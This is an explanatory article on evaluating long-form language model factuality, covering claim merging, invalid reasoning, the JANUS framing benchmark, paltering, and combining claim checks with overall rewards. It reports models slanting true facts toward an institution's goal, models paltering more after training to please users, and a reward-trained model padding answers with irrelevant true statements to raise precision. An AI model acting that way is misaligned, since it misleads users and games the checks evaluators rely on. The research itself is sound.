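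A judge that can put events in order may still accept a connection that a text only suggests. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65% of rumours that true fragments suggested but did not establish, and that having another model review the evidence helped little.

Training may make judges pay more attention to order. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) describes judges trained to assess claims about the order of events in videos. The judges' AUC fell towards chance when the researchers shuffled the frames and below chance when they reversed them, so the judges had evidently been using the order. A developer could run a similar test on a judge of text by shuffling the events in the source.

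### One biography of two people

True claims can also combine into a falsehood when they are about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models to write biographies for 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. The models received five Wikipedia passages about each name and had to use only those. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man known for American football, but the biography presents them as one person.

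In the original FActScore study, each biography was about a particular person with a known Wikipedia page, so one of these dates would have failed. With a shared name, there is no single right page. If the checker accepts support from any page about a Dick Hanley, the biography scores 100%. Citations don't solve this, since each date can have a correct citation to a different man's page.

Chiang and Lee proposed a variant called D-FActScore. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person and checks them all against the one Wikipedia page that best matches the group. If four claims in a biography fit the swimmer and two fit the other man, FActScore gives 6/6 and D-FActScore gives 4/6.

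Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models with both methods.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Grouping the claims reversed the ranking of the two open models. Llama had the higher FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, but it was worse at distinguishing the people. ChatGPT usually distinguished them, writing about 2.2 separate biographies for every 2.3 people it covered. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the scoring method is still flawed because it checks each claim separately.

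An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators but was more lenient, giving Llama 86.4%, 8 points more than they did. It also has to identify which claims a reader would connect, so, like DoveScore, it must process the whole text before checking the parts.

### The same claims in a good and a bad argument

Grouping claims by person repairs only one kind of relation between them. Chiang and Lee note that true facts can also form a false explanation, as in their absurd example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. A list of atomic claims includes both facts but omits the "because".

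Two short arguments about whales show why this matters for judging reasoning.

| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | All mammals breathe air. | All mammals breathe air. |
| Premise | Whales are mammals. | Whales breathe air. |
| Conclusion | Therefore, whales breathe air. | Therefore, whales are mammals. |

Both arguments contain the same three true claims, so both score 3/3. But the second argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, since crows also breathe air and aren't mammals. The same argument about crows would conclude that they are mammals, and it would score 2/3 because that claim is false. Claim checking thus catches bad reasoning only when it leads to a false conclusion. A user who applies the same reasoning to another case may get a wrong answer.

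In mathematics, some steps can't be checked alone. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The step "p² is even" is justified only if the proof has already established that p² = 2q². A fact checker can't confirm the step from an outside source, because p has no meaning outside the proof.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter standard. An answer is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and a filter then removes risky claims and any claims that depend on them.

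On competition mathematics, this filter produced coherently factual answers 90% of the time while keeping about 80% of the claims. The remaining steps were evidently more useful when they still fitted together. Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked a GPT model to complete the filtered answers, and at the strictest setting 10% of the completed answers contained errors. The error rate was 26% when an earlier filter had judged each claim independently, and 28% when the model had no filtered answer to build on.

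The researchers tried to draw the same kind of graph for FActScore's biographies, but the results were nonsensical, and some claims depended on each other in circles. A person's birthplace and their Nobel Prize don't follow from each other. This is why checking each claim independently works reasonably well for biographies but poorly for arguments.

Ignoring these links can inflate a score considerably. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) graded solutions to engineering problems step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.19 when each step counted separately, but 5.03 when an error also counted against the later steps that relied on it. The average fell to 4.29 when every step was assumed to depend on the one before, which is too harsh because a small early slip then also counted against unrelated parts of the solution.

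### Turning "because" and "therefore" into claims

An extractor can list the inferences in an answer as well as the facts. *AutoData* (2026), a paper on selecting training text for language models, includes a prompt for having a model quote each move from premises to a conclusion and count it as one step. A related prompt is for finding clearly invalid steps, such as conclusions that do not follow and generalisations from too few cases.

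For the invalid argument about whales, the list would then include a fourth item, "it follows that whales are mammals because they breathe air". A verifier that interprets this item correctly should reject it, so the invalid argument would score 3/4 and the valid one 4/4. The item needs to state the inference, because a verifier that checks only whether whales are mammals will accept the conclusion and miss the fault again.

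Treating each "therefore" as a claim that needs support would also expose connectives with no reasoning behind them. *ReportLogic* (2026) examined weak AI-written research reports and found phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" between passages with no real link. Some reports also jumped from a government policy to a growing market without giving the steps in between.

But many misleading texts contain no such word. The lie about Amy contains no claim that her evening with John caused the violence, and a strict extractor must not add anything to the text. If the evaluator relaxes that rule, the extractor has to guess what readers will infer. The number of possible links also grows quickly with the number of events. Twenty events form 190 pairs, most of which nobody would connect.

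Causal claims are also harder to verify than dates. A source may report that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models judged causal hypotheses with 53% to 82% accuracy. Most recognised every true hypothesis and erred only by accepting false ones. GPT-4o instead missed nearly half of the true ones.

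A checker that judges every inference correctly will still miss some faults. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that their standard does not require an answer to be relevant, so a sound argument that doesn't address the question would pass. Whether a step follows also depends partly on the reader, since a mathematician may accept a step that a schoolchild would need spelled out.

### Weighing evidence and choosing what to recommend

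Someone who asks a chatbot which treatment to choose needs it to weigh the evidence. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies errors in AI research reports, includes the case of a report that cites one clinical trial and ignores an analysis of many trials that contradicts it. The report describes the trial correctly, so the claim "the trial found that the drug worked" is true. To find the fault, a checker must look for evidence that the report doesn't mention and decide that it deserves more weight.

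Another example in DeepFact is a "50% gain" that raises a rate from 0.2% to only 0.3%. A verifier would pass the percentage because it is correct, but a reader who saw both rates might think the improvement too small to matter.

A recommendation adds the user's own priorities. Suppose that drug A relieves pain in 70% of patients and drug B in 60%, but that A often causes drowsiness. A chatbot that reports all this correctly and adds "so you should take A" has given poor advice to a lorry driver and perhaps good advice to someone who works from home. No source can settle which drug is better without knowing the person. VeriScore and Claimify would leave the recommendation out of their lists, so it would not affect the score. (The order of the facts can also favour one drug, which is a matter of framing.)

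A checker could treat "A relieves pain in more patients, therefore A is better for you" as an inference and flag that it ignores the drowsiness. The checker would then have to assess how much drowsiness matters to this user, which is a judgement about the whole answer.

Overall ratings don't reliably supply that judgement. In *DREAM* (2026), researchers planted circular arguments and unsupported claims in research reports while keeping the prose fluent. An existing score for whole reports fell by only about 9% on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. DREAM's own measure, which looks at the reasoning, fell by about 40%. The researchers designed both that measure and the test, which probably favours their measure, but this less easily explains why the existing score fell so little. A judge that reads the whole text, including the reasoning, may still reward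 fluency.

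## True claims with a slant: the JANUS experiment on framing

An answer can push a reader towards a decision even if it includes every important fact and contains no bad inference. For example, one summary of a health plan might describe the yearly limit on a family's costs as "just $8,900", while another calls the same limit "high". The figure passes a fact check in both summaries. Framing is this choice of wording, emphasis and order that steers how people understand true facts.

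*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 benchmarks related to misleading output. All of them test for fabricated content and nine test for omissions, but only three touch on true statements that mislead, and none focuses on them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a benchmark to fill this gap.

### One health plan described twice

JANUS has 160 invented scenarios, 20 each in finance, healthcare, education, law, public policy, media, business and the workplace. In each one, a person must make a decision and an institution wants a particular outcome. Each scenario includes six facts. Three favour the institution's goal, and three give the person reasons against it.

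A model summarises the facts twice, with the same request and the same shuffled order of facts. Only the system message, which sets the model's role, changes. The neutral version asks for a concise summary to support the person's decision. The other version gives the model a job and a goal, such as working as an enrolment specialist for a programme that aims to sign more families up to a health plan. It doesn't specify how to pursue the goal, and Giannouris and colleagues excluded goals that explicitly called for deception.

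The table shows how one model described four of the six facts about the health plan. The out-of-pocket maximum is the most the family would pay in a year for covered care, and coinsurance is a percentage of a medicine's price.

| Fact supplied | Neutral summary | Summary with the enrolment goal |
|---|---|---|
| The out-of-pocket maximum is $8,900. | gives the figure, then calls the limit "high" | "just $8,900" |
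| Care outside the plan's network is not covered, except in listed emergencies. | repeats the fact, then lists it as a concern | "Emergency safety net" |
| Some medicines require coinsurance instead of a fixed fee. | repeats the fact, then says costs may be unpredictable | "Manageable prescription costs" |
| Visits to a primary care doctor have a fixed fee. | repeats the fact | "no surprises" |

Both summaries start from the same six facts, which the scenario treats as true, so a difference in how they present those facts can't come from different evidence. If they had drawn on different facts, the rosier summary might have reflected better news about the plan, or false news.

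Models can still add claims that aren't on the fixed list. The summary with the enrolment goal also said that the limits on out-of-network care keep premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. Only the neutral instructions told models to stick to the facts provided. When the researchers deleted that sentence for two models, the framing results hardly changed, so the difference in instructions doesn't explain the slant. But the researchers did not count unsupported additions, and an invented benefit can make a sentence score as favourable framing. JANUS therefore separates slant from error less cleanly than its design suggests.

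### Five measures of slant

To score a summary, a language model first matches each sentence to the facts it expresses. A language model judge then gives each sentence-fact pair a framing score. The score is 1 if the wording makes the institution's goal look better than a plain statement of the fact would, −1 if it makes the goal look worse, and 0 if it does neither.

| Measure | Score for one summary |
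|---|---|
| Selection | (favourable facts included / 3) − (adverse facts included / 3) |
| Emphasis | (F − A) / (F + A), where F and A are the amounts of text about favourable and adverse facts |
| Ordering | share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first, with ties counted as half |
| Numerical specificity | 1 − (source numbers kept / source numbers supplied) |
| Framing | sum of the framing scores / number of matched sentence–fact pairs |

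JANUS reports the change in each measure:

distortion = score with the goal − neutral score.

A positive result means that the goal moved the summary in the institution's favour or, for numerical specificity, that the summary lost more numbers. Ordering compares only pairs of facts that appear in both summaries. (In JANUS this is the order in which a summary presents separate facts, so a change doesn't falsify a sequence of events as it does in MontageLie.)

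Suppose the neutral summary of the health plan states all six facts plainly, one per sentence. The table compares it with two possible summaries written for the enrolment goal. Precision here is measured against the six facts.

| Summary | Selection | Framing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, all six facts | 3/3 − 3/3 = 0 | 0/6 = 0 | 6/6 |
| Same facts, but with "just $8,900" | 3/3 − 3/3 = 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6/6 |
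| Same wording, but without the $8,900 limit | 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 0/5 = 0 | 5/5 |

The word "just" produces a framing distortion of 0.17, and leaving out the limit produces a selection distortion of 0.33, but precision is 100% in all three cases.

### Models kept the facts and changed the wording

Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 configurations of models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. They tested some models both with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the distortion for five of the 12 configurations.

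| Model | Selection | Emphasis | Ordering | Numerical specificity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0000 | 0.0146 | 0.0608 | 0.0082 | 0.1959 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.0042 | 0.0217 | 0.0354 | 0.0110 | 0.1463 |
| DeepSeek v4 | 0.0000 | −0.0277 | 0.1345 | 0.0389 | 0.1743 |
| DeepSeek v4, thinking | 0.0021 | 0.0676 | 0.1705 | 0.0260 | 0.3048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0312 | 0.1457 | 0.0851 | 0.0269 | 0.2342 |

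The selection score barely changed. A score of zero could also result from omitting favourable and adverse facts equally, but the models included nearly all of both. Across all 12 models, the summaries written for a goal included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. Llama 3.1 8B included the smallest share of adverse facts, at 95.8%.

Framing changed significantly in every model. GPT-5.4's figure of 0.1959 would result if about one fact in five went from neutral to favourable wording. In a summary that mentions each of the six facts once, that is slightly more than one fact, compared with nearly two for DeepSeek v4 with thinking. The same figures could result if half as many facts went from unfavourable to favourable wording. In the health plan example, part of the gap comes from the neutral summary, which called the limit "high".

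The goal also tended to move favourable facts earlier. For DeepSeek with thinking, among pairs of facts that appeared in both summaries, the share with the favourable fact first rose by 17 percentage points. Emphasis changed significantly in only seven of the 12 configurations. The largest change was Llama 3.1 8B's 0.1457, which means that the favourable facts' share of the text rose by about 7 percentage points.

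Giannouris and colleagues conclude that reasoning has no uniform effect on distortion, which is true of the average over the five measures. But reasoning raised the framing score in all four models they tested with and without it, though only slightly in the three Qwen models.

Distortion also varied by subject. It was greatest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones. The researchers suggest that models write more cautiously about law, and that the other three subjects resemble familiar kinds of promotion.

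Giannouris and colleagues did not calculate factual precision. Precision would be 100%, with or without the goal, for any summary that only restated the supplied facts. A checker with the six facts about the health plan would reject the claim about low premiums, so precision would fall a little in that case, but the wording "just $8,900" would not affect it.

A short instruction removed much of the slant. The researchers kept the institution's goal but told two of the models to cover every fact and not to "soften or amplify" any benefit, cost or risk. Framing distortion fell from 0.185 to 0.065 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B. But an institution that wants more enrolments has little reason to add such an instruction.

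### How reliable the framing scores are

The framing judge was Qwen3 8B, a small model. To check it, the researchers scored 100 cases by hand, split roughly equally among those it had marked 1, 0 and −1, and agreed with it on 79. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.685. Matching sentences to facts was more reliable, with 97.8% agreement and a κ of 0.881.

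The judge was somewhat generous in finding favourable wording, with scores in the audit averaging 0, compared with −0.12 for the human scores. If it were equally generous to both summaries, the difference between them would not change. But the wording often reveals which summary was written with the goal (the health plan example is headed "A Smart Choice for Your Family"), and the judge also knows what the institution wants, so it may read enthusiastic summaries less strictly.

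The choice of judge also affects the size of the result. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced the original judge, the framing distortion rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.315 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both judges found a shift in the institution's favour, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for exact figures such as GPT-5.4's 0.1959.

GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960 and revised some. Using these facts limits the experiment's relevance to real questions more than it weakens the comparison. The two summaries can be compared whether or not the health plan is real, but someone who asks a chatbot about a real plan doesn't supply six agreed facts, three on each side. As with recall, an evaluator would first have to write the list, then decide whether each fact is good or bad for that person. Mail-order refills benefit a family with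 regular prescriptions but are irrelevant to one without any. If a real plan has one benefit and nine serious drawbacks, giving both sides equal space would itself be a slant.

### Whether framing changes decisions

Giannouris and colleagues had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written with the goal. The annotators said which summary would make a reasonable person more likely to do what the institution wanted, and which gave a better impression than the full evidence justified. On the second question, they picked the summary written with the goal in 56% of their judgements for the 25 pairs with the highest JANUS scores, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. The study did not measure readers' decisions.

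The scores therefore correspond to something people can notice. But the pairs came from the two extremes, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would among typical summaries. The annotators also had the complete list of facts beside them, which most readers wouldn't, and they were predicting other people's choices.

JANUS builds on research from 1981 in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording alone can change a choice. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they instead said that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it.

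Evidence about AI-written text is less clear. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI summaries of product reviews and news interviews had a different sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) from the original. The later published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports a rate of 26% and adds an experiment with readers. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the experiment had 70 participants, who said they would buy the product 52% of the time after reading original reviews and 84% of the time after reading AI summaries.

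UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes this gap to positive framing in the summaries. Facts dropped from the summaries could also explain it, since a reader who never learns about a weak battery may buy for that reason. In the first version's results for Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which wouldn't obviously sell more products. JANUS's pairs would allow a better test, since both summaries usually contain all six facts. Researchers could show each version to a different group and compare their decisions.

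### Misleading people with true statements

Psychologists have studied a related tactic, paltering, in studies that measured decisions. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define it as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. Their example is President Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship". The present tense made the statement true, because the relationship had ended months earlier.

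In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the students earned more real money if they sold at a higher price. Every buyer planned to develop the land commercially, and each student asked whether this was the plan. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered, giving true but misleading replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

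| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty after sellers learned the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true reply misled sellers almost as effectively as the lie did. A fact-checker would have passed it because the company had built only housing.

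One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for each study, three of the other four authors say she was not involved in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to JANUS. The paltering buyer never revealed the plan, but the family considering the health plan does learn that the limit is $8,900 and can decide whether that is a lot. Having the full facts may offer some protection. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that true statements that didn't apply to a question often misled language models, but the effect nearly disappeared when the models also received the relevant facts. People may not correct themselves as well as the models did.

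Language models can also palter, at least if the term doesn't require an intention to deceive. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training them to satisfy users. After the training, the models paltered much more often, and the harm to shoppers' decisions associated with paltering nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's measure of decision quality. The harm associated with unverified claims, which a fact check can catch, stayed at about −0.5.

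This evidence is suggestive at best. An AI judge labelled the answers, and when people labelled a sample, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The trained models also made many plainly false claims about products. If the judge labelled some of these as paltering (misleading people with true statements), the results overstate the harm done by true statements.

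### Manner, substance or both

The two summaries of the health plan state the same six facts in different ways, so framing seems to be part of how an answer says something. Claimify removed "mind blowing" from a claim about a neutron star, and an extractor that similarly shortens "just $8,900" to "$8,900" will get the same claim from either summary.

But "just" also implies that $8,900 is low for such a plan, which is either true or false. The word is misleading if similar plans cap costs at $5,000, but fair if they cap them at $15,000, in which case "high" is the slanted word. "Manageable" likewise implies that this family can afford its prescriptions, which depends on its income and medicines. An extractor that drops these words loses part of what the answer claims.

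JANUS doesn't settle which word is fair, because the six facts don't include what other plans cost. Its judge measures how far the wording departs from a plain statement, whether or not the departure is justified. A strong warning about a dangerous side effect would count as framing against a drug, although a neutral tone might make the patient understand the risk less well.

Other kinds of framing imply nothing that a source could refute. If 600 people are at risk, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome, so a fact check would have to rate them equally. They differ only in wording, but that difference changes what people choose.

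One way to separate what an answer says from how it says it is to try writing out what the wording implies. "Just $8,900" implies "this limit is low compared with similar plans", which a verifier with prices for those plans could check. The buyer's reply about residential property implies "the buyer plans to build housing", which is false. The sellers evidently held the buyer responsible for that implication, since they rated a buyer who misled them with true statements almost as dishonest as one who lied.

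An evaluator should list implied claims separately, because they depend on the reader. One family may read "just" as a comparison with other plans, while another may ignore it as sales talk. Implied claims also fail Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test for extracted claims, since the statement about the buyer's past can be true while the implied claim about the plan is false. Mixing them with the explicit claims would make the precision score depend on guesses about readers. Order, emphasis and the choice between equivalent descriptions often imply nothing definite enough to list, so an evaluator has to compare the answer with another version of the same facts, as JANUS does.

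## Combining claim checks with overall ratings

An evaluator can report precision, recall and slant side by side, but a developer who trains a model with reinforcement learning has to reduce them to one number that determines which of several answers to encourage. Factual precision is a poor choice, since a model can raise it by saying less or by changing the subject. An overall rating can penalise accurate but useless answers, though it may also let tone influence the result again.

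### A reward with three parts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first posted in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined claim checks with an overall judgement to train a model at Meta. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had an average precision of 45% on six sets of factual questions, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. The researchers suspected that reasoning models had this weakness because developers had trained them mainly on mathematics and coding and had neglected facts.

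They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. After teaching it to reason first, they had it write four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, checked the answers with Google Search. (The researchers cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, since training requires thousands of checks.) Each answer then received a reward, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

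reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W.

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much the overall judgement counts. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is close to ordinary precision. Adding 1 to T avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, and it also penalizes very short answers. A single true claim gives 1/2, while 30 true claims give 30/31. Because of the logarithm in the second term, each extra supported claim adds less than the one before.

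Suppose an answer makes 40 claims, the search results support 30, and the judge prefers it to the reference. With λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, its reward is 0.866.

| Part of the reward | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30/41 | 0.732 |
| Detail | 0.01 × log(31) | 0.034 |
| Overall judgement | 0.1 × 1 | 0.100 |
| Total | | 0.866 |

If the judge preferred the reference, the total would be 0.766. Winning the comparison therefore raises the total about as much as removing five of the ten unsupported claims, which would raise the first term to 30/36, or 0.833. With λ = 0.1, the detail term would be 0.343 and the total 1.175 for an answer that wins.

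### Accurate answers to a different question

Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the model with different parts of the reward. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answers to those of the original model, so 50% means the two were equally good. All figures are averages over the six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
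|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall judgement (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers much more accurate and increased the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers less often than the originals. Adding the detail term improved both precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. F1@K would have risen too, because it depends only on those two quantities.

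The researchers looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Such statements raise both precision and detail. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, its precision is 75%. Adding ten true generalities raises that to 40 out of 50, or 80%.

In one early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision but left out what Wildes is best known for, defending John Lennon against deportation.

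Rewarding precision together with the overall judgement raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than when rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Adding a small weight for detail produced more supported claims but a slightly lower win rate, while a large weight brought back the irrelevant material.

The bonus for the overall judgement worked on average, but a model that found enough safe facts could still get a higher reward by changing the subject. Suppose the answer about Wildes contained 60 true claims, and a relevant answer contained ten claims, eight of them true. Under the main model's reward, the irrelevant answer would get 60/61, or 0.98, even if it lost the comparison. The relevant answer would get 8/11 + 0.1, or 0.83, if it won.

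### How much the win rate proves

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks human validation, which they attribute to the cost of checking long answers. Their evidence that the main model is as helpful as the original therefore rests on GPT-4o's preferences. Win rates also varied around the average, from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on a set of especially hard questions.

Llama-3.1-8B made the overall judgements during training, while GPT-4o made them in the final test. The models that extracted and verified the claims also differed between the two stages. This makes it less likely that the gains come from fitting the quirks of one model. But both claim checkers follow VeriScore's method, and the two LLM judges may favour the same style.

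The training judge first writes its own answer as a reference, then decides whether the other answer is better. It is instructed not to verify facts or let length influence it, but the instructions don't mention tone. An answer could therefore earn the 0.1 bonus through confident or warm wording.

The original model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York was full of invented details, such as listing the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. After training with the reward, the model's answer had far fewer such errors, but it added that Bellevue's link with New York University "underscores its importance" and made several similar remarks. VeriScore's rules exclude most such remarks, so only the overall judgement could reward or penalise them. One pair of answers can't show whether training encouraged them.

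Later tests suggest that the benefit also depends on the model. *Only Say What You Know* used a VeriScore reward based on this work as a baseline. The reward raised a combined precision and recall score from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but slightly lowered it for two smaller Qwen models.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward, giving a model full marks for factual accuracy only if every claim in its answer was supported. They also subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information. On questions about a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers from one model rose from 35% to 82%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2.

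Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost detail. In the first, an LLM judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one, ignoring accuracy. The answers stayed short, perhaps because the judge still rated brief, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. The second method rewarded answers for containing as many claims as the original model's, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. The overall judgement therefore did not correct excessive brevity here, although one did correct irrelevance in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

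### Three rules for two scores

The rule for combining scores can decide which answer ranks higher. Suppose answer A has a precision of 0.95 and a helpfulness rating of 0.40, while answer B has a precision of 0.80 and a helpfulness rating of 0.90. A is more accurate, but B does more of what the user wanted.

An evaluator can take a weighted sum,

score = w × precision + (1 − w) × helpfulness,

where w is the weight for precision. Another option is a gate, which disqualifies any answer that falls below a minimum on one score and ranks the rest by the other. The evaluator can also report both scores separately and leave the choice to the reader.

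| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.85 | B |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 | A |
| Helpfulness of at least 0.5, then precision | disqualified | 0.80 | B |
| Precision of at least 0.9, then helpfulness | 0.40 | disqualified | A |
| Separate reporting | 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.90 | none |

With a weighted sum, A wins whenever w is above about 0.77. Whether w should be 0.7 or 0.8 depends on how much harm an error would do compared with an unhelpful answer, which will differ between a question about drug doses and one about holiday plans.

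Tone also affects the result differently under each rule. Suppose warm wording raises A's helpfulness rating from 0.40 to 0.55 without changing its claims. With equal weights, A's score rises to 0.75 and B still wins. With a minimum helpfulness of 0.5, A qualifies and beats B on precision, so the warm wording changes the winner. If A's rating had started at 0.60, the same increase would have made no difference under that rule. If precision and helpfulness are reported separately, A's precision stays at 0.95 whatever the tone.

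### A weighted sum fitted to people's ratings

Evaluators usually choose weights by judgement, but they can also estimate them from human ratings. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, using 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had two answers written by people and two by the May 2023 version of ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers, who had ten web pages for checking facts, rated every answer from 0 to 3 for factuality and for overall acceptability. They also said whether it contained too much or too little information and whether it was too formal or too casual.

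A regression on these ratings gave the formula

acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × f − 0.739 × i − 0.335 × s.

Here f is how far the answer falls short of full factuality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable i is 1 if the amount of information is wrong and 0 if it is right, and s is defined the same way for formality. An answer that is accurate and complete but too casual gets 2.67, while one that is completely inaccurate but otherwise ideal gets 0.95.

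A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is sometimes undesirable. For example, an answer with a factuality rating of 1 and the right amount of information scores 1.63, slightly higher than the 1.58 for a more accurate answer with a factuality rating of 2 but too little information.

Factuality has by far the largest weight, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues' finding that a factual error lowered an overall score only slightly. The studies' methods may explain part of the difference. Hosking and colleagues had separate groups mark errors and give overall scores. In Kamoda and colleagues' study, the same people gave all four ratings, so they had factuality in mind when they judged acceptability. A good general impression could also have raised their factuality ratings.

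The weighted sum matched human ratings slightly better than a single overall score. When GPT-4 rated the three qualities separately and the formula combined them, the result correlated with human ratings of acceptability at 0.72, compared with 0.70 when GPT-4 rated acceptability directly. For a Llama 2 model that the researchers trained on their ratings, the figures were 0.74 and 0.72. Equal weights did about as well, raising GPT-4's correlation by 0.01 and lowering Llama 2's by 0.01.

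The improvement was larger on two older collections of human preferences, where the weighted sum picked the preferred answer 53% and 64% of the time, compared with 33% and 53% for a direct overall rating. Splitting the judgement into parts seems to have mattered more than finding the exact weights. However, none of these scores involved checking individual claims, and GPT-4 rated factuality more generously than people did. Checking claims individually might improve the factuality rating, which is the weakest part of the formula.

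### A gate against evasive answers

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of 1,719 prompts. Each prompt includes a document and a request that the model must answer from that document alone, such as a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. An LLM judge disqualifies answers that don't meet the request. An answer that qualifies passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

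The gate exists for answers like this one about wind energy:

> Wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too.

The document supports all of this, so without the gate the answer would get full marks, even though it names none of the challenges and gives no details.

Every extra claim is another chance of an error, so requiring every claim to pass strongly favors short answers. Offsetting this would need a strict check that answers meet the request, but the check in FACTS Grounding is lenient. It disqualifies an answer only if all three judge models agree that the answer fails to meet the request. This lowered most models' scores by one to three points and swapped the top two models, although their scores were so close that the order means little.

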